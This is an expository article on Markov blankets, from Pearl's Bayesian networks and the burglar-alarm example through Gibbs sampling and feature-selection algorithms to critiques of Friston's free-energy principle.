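# The Markov blanket: from Pearl's Bayesian networks to agent boundaries

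## What is a Markov blanket?

In probability theory and machine learning, a Markov blanket of a variable is a set of other variables in a model such that, once their values are known, the rest of the model gives no further information about that variable. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). He had used such sets a year earlier, in *Evidential reasoning using stochastic simulation of causal models* (1987), to simulate probabilistic models efficiently. Statisticians still use them for that purpose and to choose the inputs to a prediction. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later interpreted the Markov blanket physically, as the boundary of a living system.

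### Independence and information

A random variable is a quantity with several possible values and a probability for each. A standard example uses a house with a burglar alarm. A burglary usually sets the alarm off, and a minor earthquake sometimes does. A neighbour who hears the alarm may call, and a radio station may report the earthquake. This gives five yes-or-no variables: Burglary, Earthquake, Alarm, Call and Radio. The structure of the example follows Sheldon's lecture *Directed Graphical Models*, and the probabilities come from Nicholson and Korb's lecture *Introduction to Bayesian Networks*. A burglary has probability 0.01 and an earthquake 0.02. The alarm rings with probability 0.95 if both happen, 0.94 if only a burglary happens, 0.29 if only an earthquake happens, and 0.001 if neither happens.

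Burglary and Call are not independent, because a call from the neighbour is evidence of a burglary. But someone standing in the house, who can hear that the alarm is ringing, learns nothing more about burglars when the phone rings too. Burglary and Call are conditionally independent given Alarm. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, define the relation as follows: X and Y are conditionally independent given Z when

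p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) · p(y | z)

for all values x, y and z such that z has a probability above zero. The bar means "given", and each letter may stand for a single variable or a whole set.

Independence in this sense is all or nothing. Conditional mutual information is a measure of how far two variables fall short of it:

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(x, y, z) · log₂ ( p(x, y | z) / ( p(x | z) · p(y | z) ) )

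The sum runs over all combinations of values, and the result is in bits. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z.

### Bayesian networks and their paths

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are random variables, each with a table of its probabilities given its parents. The parents of a node are the nodes with an arrow into it, and its children are the nodes that its own arrows reach. The probability of any complete state of affairs is the product of one entry from each table:

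p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ p(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

For the house, with each variable shortened to its initial, this comes to

p(b, e, a, c, r) = p(b) · p(e) · p(a | b, e) · p(c | a) · p(r | e)

A single table for all five variables would need 31 separate numbers, but these five small tables need only ten because they rely on independence between variables. Sheldon points out that the product formula is equivalent to each variable being independent, given its parents, of everything that does not descend from it. Sheldon also warns that the arrows need not run from cause to effect. They do in the alarm network, but the mathematics does not depend on it.

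One can find many further independences by tracing paths between nodes in the graph, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Paths contain three kinds of junction, and the alarm network has all of them. In the chain Burglary → Alarm → Call, information passes from one end to the other unless one knows the middle node. The same is true of Alarm ← Earthquake → Radio, where the middle node is a common cause. A radio report of an earthquake makes a ringing alarm more likely, but not for someone who already knows whether there was an earthquake.

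In Burglary → Alarm ← Earthquake, the alarm is a common effect, and the rule is reversed. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, so the path is blocked as long as one knows nothing about the alarm. Knowing the state of the alarm opens the path, and so does knowing one of its descendants, such as Call, since a call is evidence about the alarm. If a set of variables blocks every path between X and Y, then X and Y are conditionally independent given that set, in every distribution that factorises along the graph. Pearl and colleagues call this criterion d-separation. The converse can fail, because particular numbers in the probability tables may produce independences that the graph does not show. Faithfulness is the assumption that this does not happen.

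An open path can have a strong effect. Before any evidence, a burglary has probability 0.01. When the alarm rings, this rises to about 0.58. Learning that there was an earthquake then lowers it to about 0.03, while learning that there was none raises it to about 0.90. Textbooks call the drop "explaining away" because the earthquake already accounts for the alarm.

The mutual information between Burglary and Earthquake is zero before anything is observed and about 0.62 bits once the alarm is known to be ringing. Their conditional mutual information given Alarm is only about 0.01 bits, because it averages over ringing and silence, and the alarm rings in fewer than 2% of cases. Two variables can therefore depend strongly on each other in rare cases even when their conditional mutual information is near zero.

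### Deriving the blanket

Suppose someone knows the value of every variable in a network except one, x. The probability of x given all the rest is the probability of the complete state divided by the sum of that same expression over all possible values of x. Both are products of table entries. Any factor that does not contain x is the same above and below the line, and so it cancels. The variable x occurs only in its own table and in the tables of its children, which leaves

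p(x | everything else) ∝ p(x | parents of x) · ∏ p(child | parents of that child)

where ∝ means "proportional to" and the product runs over the children of x. The variables that still appear are the parents of x, its children, and the other parents of those children, or co-parents. Together they form a Markov blanket of x.

For Burglary, the factors p(e), p(c | a) and p(r | e) cancel, leaving p(b) · p(a | b, e). When the alarm rings after an earthquake, this product is 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 for "burglary" and 0.99 × 0.29 = 0.2871 for "no burglary". The probability of a burglary is the first value divided by their sum, or about 3%, as before. Call and Radio do not enter the calculation, so a phone call or news bulletin would not change the result.

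The blanket of Burglary is therefore Alarm, its child, and Earthquake, its co-parent. A node's direct neighbours are not always enough, as the drop from 0.58 to 0.03 shows. Knowing the child opens a path between the node and its co-parent, which closes only when the co-parent is also known. The same rule gives Alarm, Radio and Burglary for Earthquake, and Alarm alone for Call.

### Markov blanket and Markov boundary

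Pearl's definition is wider than this recipe. *Markov Blanket and Markov Boundary of Multiple Variables* (Liu and Liu, 2018) restates that a Markov blanket is any set of variables that makes the target conditionally independent of all the rest, and that a Markov boundary is a Markov blanket with no proper subset that is also a Markov blanket. Adding variables to a blanket always gives another blanket. For Burglary, {Alarm, Earthquake}, {Alarm, Earthquake, Radio} and the set of all four other variables are all Markov blankets, but only the first is a Markov boundary.

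Later writers often say "Markov blanket" when they mean the Markov boundary. Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski (2026) note this usage in *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* and adopt it themselves. It does little harm when the parents, children and co-parents are a minimal set, but Pearl and colleagues noted in 1989 that in general they are not.

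The size of the set depends partly on how someone drew the graph. Nicholson and Korb give an example with two neighbours, John and Mary, and no radio. If one adds the variables in the order Mary's call, John's call, Earthquake, Burglary, Alarm, every pair of nodes needs an arrow, and the tables hold as many numbers as the full joint table. In that graph, the parents, children and co-parents of Burglary are all four other variables. The distribution is unchanged, so Alarm and Earthquake would still be enough to make Burglary independent of the two calls.

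### When the Markov boundary is unique

A variable may have more than one Markov boundary, but it has only one if the distribution is strictly positive, meaning that every combination of values has a probability above zero. Strictly positive distributions have what Pearl and colleagues call the intersection property: if X is independent of Y given Z and W, and independent of W given Z and Y, then X is independent of Y and W together given Z alone.

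*Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (2023) derives uniqueness from the intersection property. Suppose X had two different Markov boundaries. Given the first, the variables that belong only to the second add no information about X, and vice versa. By the intersection property, the variables that the two sets share are enough to make both remainders uninformative, so the shared part is itself a Markov blanket. But it is smaller than either set, which is a contradiction because a Markov boundary cannot contain a smaller Markov blanket.

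In the alarm network, if the tables for Call and Radio contain no zeros or ones, every combination of values has positive probability and {Alarm, Earthquake} is the only Markov boundary of Burglary. Uniqueness doesn't require strict positivity, though. *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* (2015) gives another sufficient condition for continuous variables: the density is continuous, and lines parallel to the axes connect the region where it is above zero. The intersection property is itself sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness.

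The simplest way to make a Markov boundary non-unique is to copy a variable. If we add a Panel in the hallway that lights up exactly when the alarm rings, {Alarm, Earthquake} and {Panel, Earthquake} are both Markov boundaries of Burglary, and the probabilities give no reason to prefer either. The distribution is no longer strictly positive, because a lit panel with a silent alarm is impossible.

In *On the Boundary Between Qualitative and Quantitative Measures of Causal Effects*, Wang and Wang (2017) prove a test for whether a target has more than one Markov boundary. A variable is essential if it is still informative about the target when all the other variables are known. The essential variables are exactly those in every Markov boundary, and there is only one Markov boundary if and only if the essential variables themselves form a Markov boundary. With the panel installed, Earthquake is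 essential to Burglary, but Alarm and Panel are not, since each is redundant given the other. Earthquake alone is not a Markov blanket, so there must be several Markov boundaries.

If the panel's bulb sometimes fails at random, Panel is no longer an exact copy of Alarm. Alarm then carries strictly more information, and {Alarm, Earthquake} is again the only Markov boundary. Wang and Wang show more generally that adding a little independent noise to every variable outside one chosen Markov boundary makes that boundary unique. But the noise could equally have been on Alarm instead of Panel, so which set is the Markov boundary may depend on a very small feature of the distribution.

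Quantities that must add up to a fixed total cause the same problem, even when none is a copy of another. If four shares sum to one and an outcome depends on the first two only through their sum, then the last two shares predict the outcome just as well, because their sum determines the sum of the first two. *Compositional Covariate Importance Testing via Partial Conjunction of Bivariate Hypotheses* (2025) describes this case and notes that it is fragile. Multiplying the second share by 0.999 in the formula for the outcome removes the ambiguity, except for the trivial alternative of using all the shares but one.

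A Markov boundary describes information and can be a poor guide to causes. With the panel installed, the conditional mutual information between Burglary and Alarm given Panel and Earthquake is zero, although burglaries still set off the alarm as often as before. Wang and Wang require a measure of causal strength to be computable from the joint distribution, to vary continuously with it, to be zero for a variable outside a unique Markov boundary, and to be clearly positive for one inside it. They prove that no measure can meet all four requirements if a possible cause belongs to some but not all of the effect's Markov boundaries.

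### Groups, undirected graphs and time

The definition and derivation also apply to groups of variables. The only factors that remain after the cancellation are those that contain a member of the group, so the parents, children and co-parents of all the members, excluding the members themselves, form a blanket for the group. For Burglary and Alarm together, this blanket is Earthquake and Call.

This union rule can fail when Markov blankets come from the distribution instead of the graph. Liu and Liu prove the rule under a condition that excludes interchangeable variables, such as Alarm and the hallway panel. Panel alone is a Markov blanket of Alarm, and Alarm alone is a Markov blanket of Panel. Joining the two blankets and removing Alarm and Panel leaves the empty set, which is not a Markov blanket of the pair because Burglary is informative about them.

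Markov random fields are models whose graphs have edges without arrows. Blocking is simpler in these graphs, since a set of nodes separates two others if every path between them runs through the set. A node's neighbours are therefore a Markov blanket. Redrawing the alarm network without arrows requires adding an edge between Burglary and Earthquake, because they share a child. Burglary's neighbours are then Alarm and Earthquake, the same two nodes that formed its blanket before, but the graph no longer shows that burglaries and earthquakes are independent when nothing is known about the alarm.

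Bayesian networks do not allow cycles, so the standard way to model a system with feedback is to give each variable a separate node for each time step. For example, a heater warms a room, and the room's temperature switches the heater on or off. The temperature at noon affects the heater at one o'clock, which affects the temperature at two. Every arrow points forward in time, so no path leads back to its start. Nicholson and Korb describe networks of this kind, in which each state depends only on the state one step before. These networks grow quickly, so people usually keep only two time steps in memory.

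Blankets in such a network extend over time. In a Markov chain, where each state depends only on the last, Pearl and colleagues show that a state's blanket consists of the states immediately before and after it. Suppose the room's temperature depends on the temperature and the heater an hour earlier, and the heater depends, not quite reliably, on the temperature an hour earlier. The blanket of the noon temperature is then the temperature and heater at eleven, the temperature and heater at one, and the heater at noon, which is a co-parent of the temperature at one.

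If the weather outside also affects the room, and we treat the heater's states at all hours as one group, that group's blanket contains the room's temperature and the outdoor temperature at every hour. The outdoor temperature is included because it and the heater both affect the room, even though they have no direct contact. A room that stayed warm through a freezing night is evidence that the heater was on.

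## How is the blanket used in sampling and in choosing features?

Statisticians simulating a Bayesian network already have its graph and can read each variable's blanket off it. When they choose inputs for a prediction, they usually have only a table of data and must infer the blanket from it, which is much harder.

### Gibbs sampling

Chin and Cooper (1987) noted in *Stochastic Simulation of Bayesian Belief Networks* that all known exact methods for computing probabilities in general Bayesian networks take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, so people often estimate the probabilities by simulation instead. The simplest way is to draw each variable after its parents, repeat this many times, and count how often an event occurs. But if we know that the alarm is ringing, we can use only the runs in which it rings, which are fewer than 2% of the total in the alarm network.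 With twenty observations to match, we would have to discard almost every run.

Pearl's 1987 paper, *Evidential reasoning using stochastic simulation of causal models*, gave a method in which every run agrees with the observations. Statisticians now call it Gibbs sampling, while Fung and Chang, in *Weighing and Integrating Evidence for Stochastic Simulation in Bayesian Networks*, called it the Markov blanket algorithm. It works as follows:

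1. Fix each observed variable at its observed value, and give the others any starting values.
2. Pick an unobserved variable, compute its distribution given the current values of its Markov blanket, and draw a new value from that distribution.
3. Do the same for every other unobserved variable. This completes one sweep.
4. Repeat for many sweeps and discard the early ones, which still depend on the starting values. The textbook section *8.6 Stochastic Simulation* calls these the burn-in period. The share of the remaining sweeps in which an event occurs is the estimate of its probability.

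Suppose the alarm is ringing and we know nothing else. The sampler sets Burglary to true with probability about 0.03 if Earthquake is currently true and about 0.90 if Earthquake is currently false, without using the values of Call or Radio. Each update only multiplies a few table entries, so the computation it requires depends on the size of the blanket, not the size of the network.

The sampler then redraws Earthquake. Radio belongs to Earthquake's blanket, but it is unobserved and has no children, so we can delete it without changing the answer. The sampler sets Earthquake to true with probability about 0.02 when Burglary is true and about 0.86 when Burglary is false. The two variables therefore tend to be in opposite states, and a simulated burglary lasts about nine sweeps on average. Because successive sweeps resemble each other, the sampler needs more of them than it would if the draws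 were independent. The share of sweeps with a burglary still settles at the correct value of 0.58.

Stronger links make this much worse. Chin and Cooper's simplest example has two yes-or-no variables, each true half the time, that agree with probability 0.999. Once both are true, each redraw almost certainly leaves them true, so they stay true for about 500 sweeps. Someone who stopped earlier could easily conclude that both are always true. The sampler needs 500 times as many runs here as independent draws would, whereas Pearl had expected dozens of runs to give reasonable accuracy.

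In another example, an observed result has two possible explanations, both rare. The sampler stays at one explanation for about 100 sweeps before leaving it. Ordinary forward simulation, the method Pearl meant to improve on, yields a usable run about once in 25 attempts, so it is faster for this network.

Gibbs sampling fails completely when one variable determines another exactly. For example, the hallway panel lights up exactly when the alarm rings. If neither is observed and both start off, the dark panel forces the alarm to stay silent and the silent alarm forces the panel to stay dark, so the sampler never produces a ringing alarm. Chin and Cooper suggest redrawing such variables together as if they were one. This doesn't help with links that are strong but not exact, though removing a variable and folding its probabilities into its neighbours' tables sometimes does. *Prune Sampling*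 (2019) presents a sampler that converges even with deterministic links, but each step takes so long that standard methods still do better on large networks.

### The smallest sufficient set of inputs

In a prediction problem, a set of input variables, or features, is sufficient if it is a Markov blanket of the target. When the distribution is strictly positive, the smallest such set is unique and is called the Markov boundary.

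The predictor and the way it is scored determine whether the Markov boundary is also the best set of features to use. *Local Causal and Markov Blanket Induction for Causal Discovery and Feature Selection* (Aliferis, Statnikov and colleagues, 2010) states two conditions. The predictor must be able to learn the target's distribution given the boundary, and the score must reward predicting that whole distribution accurately with as few variables as possible. For example, a variable that affects only how widely the target varies belongs to the boundary but doesn't help predict the target's average.

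The full table is sufficient too, so with unlimited data nobody would need to drop any columns to predict well. The gain comes from having limited data. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, give the formula for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed variables. If the p features in use are sufficient and there are n rows, estimating the coefficients adds an expected squared error of

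σ² · p / (n − p − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the target. With 1,000 rows and a boundary of ten variables, this is about 1% of the noise variance. With 500 columns it is about 100%, so the redundant columns roughly double the error.

Finding the smallest optimal set of features can require testing every subset, even with unlimited data. Nilsson, Peña and colleagues (2007) proved that if the distribution is strictly positive, one can find this set by starting with all the features and removing redundant ones one at a time. They argue that measurement noise makes most real distributions strictly positive. But the guarantee only holds in the limit of a large sample, and testing a feature given hundreds of others takes far more data than most people have.

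### Searching for the boundary

Koller and Sahami (1996), in *Toward Optimal Feature Selection*, were the first to use Markov blankets to choose features. Their method starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the feature that a few others come closest to making redundant. The user decides how many features to keep. Tsamardinos, Aliferis and Statnikov (2003), in *Algorithms for Large Scale Markov Blanket Discovery*, point out that this heuristic is not guaranteed to find the Markov boundary.

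*Bayesian Network Induction via Local Neighborhoods* (Margaritis and Thrun, 1999) introduced Grow-Shrink, the first published method with such a guarantee, for reconstructing whole networks. The algorithm starts with an empty set. In the growing phase, it adds any variable that depends on the target given the current set, until no such variables remain. In the shrinking phase, it removes any variable that is independent of the target given the rest of the set.

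For example, suppose the target is Burglary and the search considers Call, Radio, Earthquake and Alarm in that order. Call enters because a phone call is evidence of a burglary. Radio enters next because, given a call, a report of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. Earthquake and Alarm then enter. Once both are in the set, Call and Radio provide no further information about Burglary, so the shrinking phase removes them. The remaining variables, Alarm and Earthquake, form the Markov boundary.

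The number of tests grows in proportion to the number of variables, but the tests need a lot of data. Ten yes-or-no variables in the current set split the rows into 1,024 groups, and each group needs enough rows to show whether the next variable matters. Aliferis and colleagues say the required sample grows exponentially with the size of the blanket, which often forces Grow-Shrink to stop before it has found the whole blanket.

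The order in which the search considers variables also matters. Grow-Shrink ranks them once, by how strongly each is associated with the target on its own. Co-parents rank low because their association with the target may appear only once something is known about their shared child. Earthquake, for example, has no association with Burglary until one knows something about the alarm. Many unnecessary variables may enter the set before the co-parents and make later tests unreliable. IAMB, introduced by Tsamardinos and colleagues, recalculates the ranking after each addition, given everything already in the set. A co-parent can then enter soon after the child it shares with the target.

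They compared the two algorithms on random networks, using a score where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. When the blanket contained one co-parent, IAMB scored 92 and Grow-Shrink 87. With four co-parents, IAMB scored 87 and Grow-Shrink 74. But IAMB's recalculation uses more data, and they recommend the simpler methods for samples below 300.

*HITON* (Aliferis, Tsamardinos and Statnikov, 2003) further reduced the amount of data needed. HITON first looks for parents and children, using tests that condition on small groups of variables instead of the whole current set, and then looks for co-parents. When its inventors compared it with 16 other methods on nine human cancer data sets, it did best on a combination of accuracy and small feature sets.

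An approximate blanket can also be good enough. In 2001 a team won the KDD Cup, a data-mining competition, on a problem with 139,351 variables describing possible drug molecules. They first kept only the 200 variables most strongly associated with the target, which could easily have thrown away co-parents, and then looked for a blanket among those 200.

### When causes look irrelevant

Grow-Shrink and its successors rely on faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. The standard counterexample is exclusive-or. Suppose a lamp has two switches and is on exactly when one is up and the other is down. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, knowing the position of one leaves the lamp's chance of being on at 50%, even though the two positions together determine whether it is on.

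The two switches are the lamp's only Markov boundary, but Grow-Shrink returns an empty set. Neither switch is informative about the lamp on its own, so the growing phase adds nothing. Occasional faults in the wiring would make the distribution strictly positive, but the search would still fail. Removing features one by one from the full set would work, given enough data, since each switch is informative when the other is in the set.

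A small change in the probabilities can break an exact case like this. If the second switch were up 60% of the time, the lamp would be on 60% of the time with the first switch down and 40% with it up. A large sample would show the difference, but a small one might not, so near-failures of faithfulness are a problem in practice.

Lee and colleagues show this with a target that has three causes, each true half the time. The target is true with probability 0.9 if exactly one cause is true, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Each cause on its own lowers the target's probability of being true from 50% when the cause is false to 30% when it is true. But a test at the 1% significance level will often miss a difference of this size in 100 samples. Grow-Shrink recovered only 28% of the blanket members from 100 samples, and all of them from 1,000.

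Their own algorithm also tests each variable together with up to k others and can add the whole group at once. With 100 samples, it recovered 78% of the blanket's members for k = 1 and all of them for k = 2. It also solved a three-cause version of exclusive-or in which even pairs of causes look irrelevant, while Grow-Shrink found almost nothing.

On larger networks, searching with k = 2 can be slow and less accurate than with k = 1. Lee and colleagues drew 5,000 samples from standard test networks and scored each method by F1, which combines the share of blanket members it found with the share of its choices that were correct. On a network about car insurance, their algorithm scored 0.73 with k = 2, against 0.70 for the best older method and 0.46 for Grow-Shrink. On a network called Barley, whose variables have many possible values, it scored 0.52 with k = 1 but only 0.31 with k = 2, because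 the larger tests had too few rows in each group. The k = 2 search on Barley took over five minutes, while the older methods took one or two seconds.

### Does the boundary improve predictions?

Wan and colleagues tested whether using only the Markov boundary gives better predictions than using all the features. They used 3,450 artificial tables, each with 1,000 rows and between 40 and 1,000 features. They generated the tables from random networks, so they knew the true boundary in every case.

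The true boundary reduced error by very different amounts across methods. The median reduction was 35% for ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its coefficients but keeps them all. It was 24% for a neural network, 18% for TabICL and 12% for TabPFN. TabICL and TabPFN are large models already trained on millions of artificial tables, so they can predict from a new table without further training. The median reduction was only 4% for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and 2% for LASSO, a linear method that sets many coefficients to zero. Both already do much of the feature selection themselves. The gains were largest when there were many features and most were redundant.

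Estimated boundaries did much worse. The table gives the average share of boundary members found, the share of choices that were correct, and how often the estimated set gave better predictions than all the features.

| Features | Method | Members found | Choices correct | Better with ridge | Better with TabPFN | Better with XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Grow-Shrink | 69.1% | 84.4% | 48.6% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
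| 40 | HITON | 43.2% | 76.4% | 10.5% | 5.0% | 25.3% |
| 100 | Grow-Shrink | 61.0% | 71.1% | 35.4% | 39.1% | 43.8% |
| 100 | HITON | 18.0% | 57.6% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| 200 | Grow-Shrink | 75.2% | 57.0% | 98.9% | 37.4% | 77.9% |
| 200 | HITON | 48.5% | 81.8% | 58.0% | 1.1% | 55.8% |

Wan and colleagues conclude that using only the features in an estimated boundary rarely beats using the full table. That is fair for TabPFN, and for HITON below 200 features, but too strong for Grow-Shrink, which helped ridge regression and XGBoost about half the time on most of the smaller tables and usually helped them at 200 features.

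They attribute the disappointing results to three causes. One is scale, because the search algorithms produced no results for the widest tables, where the true boundary helps most. A third method, GES, which searches over whole graphs, finished only 9% of the tasks with 80 features and none with 100. Scale is a less clear explanation for Grow-Shrink, which they ran only up to 200 features even though it finished every task of that size in about eight seconds.

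Another cause is that the algorithms try to recover the right set, and the usual measures of success count a missed variable and a spare one as equal errors, though they affect prediction very differently. A spare variable only adds a coefficient to estimate, which raises the expected squared error by roughly σ²/n, an amount that shrinks as the data grow. If we include Radio unnecessarily when predicting burglaries, we only have to learn that it makes no difference. Missing a variable loses information that no amount of data on the others can replace. If we leave out Earthquake, we will give burglary a probability of 0.58 whenever the alarm rings, although the correct probability is 0.03 after an earthquake and 0.90 otherwise.

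Wan and colleagues checked this by removing variables from the true boundary or adding others to it. Leaving out a true member did more harm than adding a spare variable in every case they report. The ratio of the two harms was largest for LASSO, which spare variables barely affect, and for ridge regression it fell as the tables got wider. They estimate that TabPFN does better with a selected set than with all the features only if the set contains more than about 80% of the boundary, and none of the search algorithms averaged that much at any size. HITON in particular tends to leave out true members to avoid including false ones.

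The remaining cause is that aiming for the exact boundary is needlessly strict, since many larger blankets still predict better than the full table. When Wan and colleagues added the boundaries of the boundary's members, predictions got worse only gradually. Keeping just the target's parents and children, without the co-parents, made predictions clearly worse. They suggest training models to predict the target and choose the features together, with a heavier penalty for missing a boundary variable than for including an unnecessary one.

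The gains were largest when a table had a small boundary among many redundant columns, but we can't tell from artificial tables how often real ones are like this. The networks were random and had no hidden variables, and real data often lack a known boundary to check against. The study also covered only numerical targets and did not tune the predictors to each table. HITON's success on the cancer data suggests that estimated boundaries can do better in practice than they did in this study, although that comparison also rewarded small feature sets.

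### Stable blankets

Wan and colleagues also assumed that the same network generated the data for training and for testing. In practice, the network may change in between. Suppose someone replaces the house alarm with a cheaper one that goes off on 5% of quiet nights instead of 0.1%. When it rings and there has been no earthquake, the probability of a burglary is now about 0.16, but a predictor trained on the old alarm will still give 0.90. The Markov boundary of Burglary is still Alarm and Earthquake, but their relationship to Burglary has changed.

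*Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) studies sets of predictors that avoid this problem. The idea comes from earlier work on stabilized regression, a method for finding relationships that hold across different environments. A stable blanket excludes every child of the target that an intervention acts on directly, along with all of those children's descendants. It is the smallest set of the remaining variables that, once known, makes the rest of them uninformative about the target. Interventions on the target's parents do no harm because they don't change how the target responds to its parents.

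In one of Xiang's examples, the stable blanket keeps four of the six variables in the Markov blanket, but the loss can be much greater. If the alarm may change, we must exclude both Alarm and Call when predicting burglaries. Earthquake and Radio remain, but neither is informative without the alarm, so the stable blanket is empty and the best stable prediction is always 1%. If only the neighbour's habits may change, the stable blanket is still Alarm and Earthquake, because Call is not a child of Burglary.

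These constructions assume that we observe every relevant variable and that the graph has no cycles. Xiang extends them to hidden variables and to feedback, such as that between price and supply. When there is a hidden common cause, we may need to include predictors with no direct link to the target. For some graphs with hidden variables, no stable set of predictors exists.

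## Does Friston's blanket mark the boundary of a living system?

In sampling and feature selection, a Markov blanket is a set of variables in someone's model. Karl Friston also uses the term for physical things, such as the membrane of a cell. This use is part of his free-energy principle, the claim that a system which keeps itself distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were inferring their state. Friston had earlier argued that living things must minimise free energy, since otherwise they would fall apart. In *Life as we know it* (2013), he reversed the argument, claiming that anything that persists will appear to minimise free energy, and that lifelike behaviour is almost inevitable wherever parts interact only over short distances.

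### From a steady state to beliefs

Friston starts with a system that changes partly by fixed laws and partly at random. He assumes that it is ergodic, meaning that over a long period the share of time it spends in each state settles to a fixed value. We can treat these shares as probabilities and call them the steady-state distribution, p*.

Friston then divides the system's variables into four groups. The sensory and active states together form the blanket. The table shows the groups for a cell, which is Friston's own example, and for a thermostat, which is simpler.

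| States | Directly influenced by | In a cell | In a thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| External (ψ) | ψ, s, a | Surroundings | Room temperature |
| Sensory (s) | ψ, s, a | Surface | Thermometer |
| Active (a) | s, a, λ | Filaments beneath the surface | Heater |
| Internal (λ) | s, a, λ | Interior | Controller |

External and internal states affect each other only through the blanket. The room affects the controller through the thermometer, and the controller affects the room through the heater.

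Random disturbances spread the system's states out, so a steady state can last only if the laws of motion push back towards the states that the system occupies most often. Friston compares this motion to climbing a winding mountain path, where height is the logarithm of the steady-state density p*. The internal and active states climb too, even though the height depends partly on external states, which do not directly influence them. Friston concludes that the internal and active states behave as if they knew what was going on outside.

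He expresses this with the free energy:

F(s, a, λ) = −ln p*(s, a, λ) + D[ q(ψ | λ) ‖ p*(ψ | s, a, λ) ]

The first term is the surprise, which is high for states that the system rarely occupies. In the second term, q(ψ | λ) is a probability distribution over external states that depends on the internal state, and Friston interprets it as a belief. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far this belief is from the correct distribution given the blanket and the internal state. D is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

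Friston's free-energy lemma states that the internal and active states move in ways that reduce the free energy F, and his proof concludes that the belief then equals the correct distribution. For example, the controller's state would encode a correct estimate of the room's temperature. Since F is never smaller than the surprise, keeping F low would also keep the surprise low, and so keep the system within a limited range of states. Friston connects this with how organisms maintain themselves.

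### The primordial soup

Friston illustrated the argument with a simulated "primordial soup" of 128 particles moving in a plane. Each particle has a position, a velocity and three values that represent its chemical or electrical state and follow a standard set of chaotic equations. Particles within one unit of each other influence each other's chemical states. They repel each other strongly at close range, and those with similar chemical states attract each other weakly. Friston chose a third of the particles at random and stopped them from influencing the chemistry of the others.

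He found the blanket as follows:

1. He ran the simulation for 2,048 seconds and built a coupling matrix A, with a one for every pair of particles that were chemically coupled at least once in the last 256 seconds and a zero for every other pair.
2. He computed B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA, whose three terms pick out each particle's children, parents and co-parents.
3. He used the main eigenvector of B to score how strongly each particle belonged to the most densely connected cluster, and labelled the eight highest-scoring particles internal.
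4. He used B to find the parents, children and co-parents of those eight, which formed the blanket. Blanket particles that external particles influenced were sensory, and the others were active.

This left 82 external particles and therefore 38 in the blanket. The internal particles sat close together, with the blanket around them like a membrane. When Friston stopped the internal, sensory or active particles from influencing their neighbours' chemistry, the structure broke up.

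Friston also tested whether the chemistry of the internal particles could predict the movements of the external ones. As a control, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time. Five external particles scored higher than any in the control, which would happen by chance with a probability of about 0.0005. The best-predicted particle was the furthest from the interior.

This is good evidence that the inside and the outside were statistically related, but coupled systems usually are. It doesn't show that the internal particles encoded the correct distribution over external states. Friston also didn't test whether the two were independent once the blanket's state was known, which is the defining property of a Markov blanket. The structure's break-up has a simpler explanation than failed inference, since the particles attract each other only when their chemical states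 are similar, and cutting the chemical links removes much of what holds them together.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) questions the choices behind the labels. The matrix records chemical influence but leaves out the mechanical forces, which also act between particles. A different threshold for counting two particles as connected would give a different matrix. Friston also fixed the number of internal particles at eight in advance. The particles are densely packed and interact only at short range, so it is unsurprising that the neighbours of a central cluster surround it.

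### Missing links and conditional independence

Friston identified the soup's blanket by the absence of direct coupling between internal and external particles. Later versions of the theory instead define the blanket by the conditional independence of internal and external states, given the present sensory and active states. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, proved that neither condition implies the other.

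The thermostat shows that conditional independence can fail even when there are no direct links. Suppose the thermometer is noisy and the controller averages its readings over the last ten minutes. The room still affects the controller only through the thermometer. But even if we know the present reading and whether the heater is on, we can learn more about the room from the controller's average, because it includes earlier readings. Knowing the full history of the thermometer and heater would restore the independence, but the steady-state distribution covers only present values.

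This is awkward for a theory of inference. A good estimator improves on a single noisy reading by combining past observations, but the independence condition rules out any internal state that carries the extra information those observations provide.

Biehl and colleagues give an exact example with one internal, one external, one sensory and one active variable, and normally distributed noise. The internal and external variables don't directly influence each other, but with the numbers in the example, they still have a correlation of about 0.15 once the sensory and active variables are known. In a second example, the internal and external variables directly influence each other, but the effects cancel, so the two are conditionally independent.

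They also prove that the free-energy lemma is false as stated, even when both conditions hold. The lemma requires the divergence D to stay the same when the active or internal state changes, apart from possible exceptions when some variables have no noise of their own. Suppose that all the variables are normally distributed and that the best estimate of the external state, given the blanket, is

αs + βa

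where α and β are fixed numbers. The belief q depends only on λ, so it cannot follow a change in a. If β is not zero, changing a moves the correct distribution but leaves q where it was, which changes the divergence. No choice of q can prevent this, so the lemma fails.

If β is zero and α is not, a suitable q exists, but its mean must be the same for every internal state, so this "belief" never responds to evidence. The mean can also be any number, however far from the correct one. Biehl and colleagues prove more generally that, even where the lemma holds, the divergence between the belief and the correct distribution can be arbitrarily large.

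The proof removes Friston's original reason for saying that internal states appear to perform Bayesian inference. It does not affect models that assume an agent minimises free energy, as many models of the brain do. Biehl and colleagues say that their results do not rule out the general ideas behind the free energy principle.

### How common are blankets?

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) replied in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* with a newer version of the argument. They define a "thing" as something with a Markov blanket, and argue that any thing with a steady state can be described as performing an elementary kind of Bayesian inference. This definition avoids the problem of deriving conditional independence from missing links, but it also weakens the claim. In 2013 Friston had argued that short-range interactions make blankets almost inevitable, whereas the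 definition leaves open which physical systems have them.

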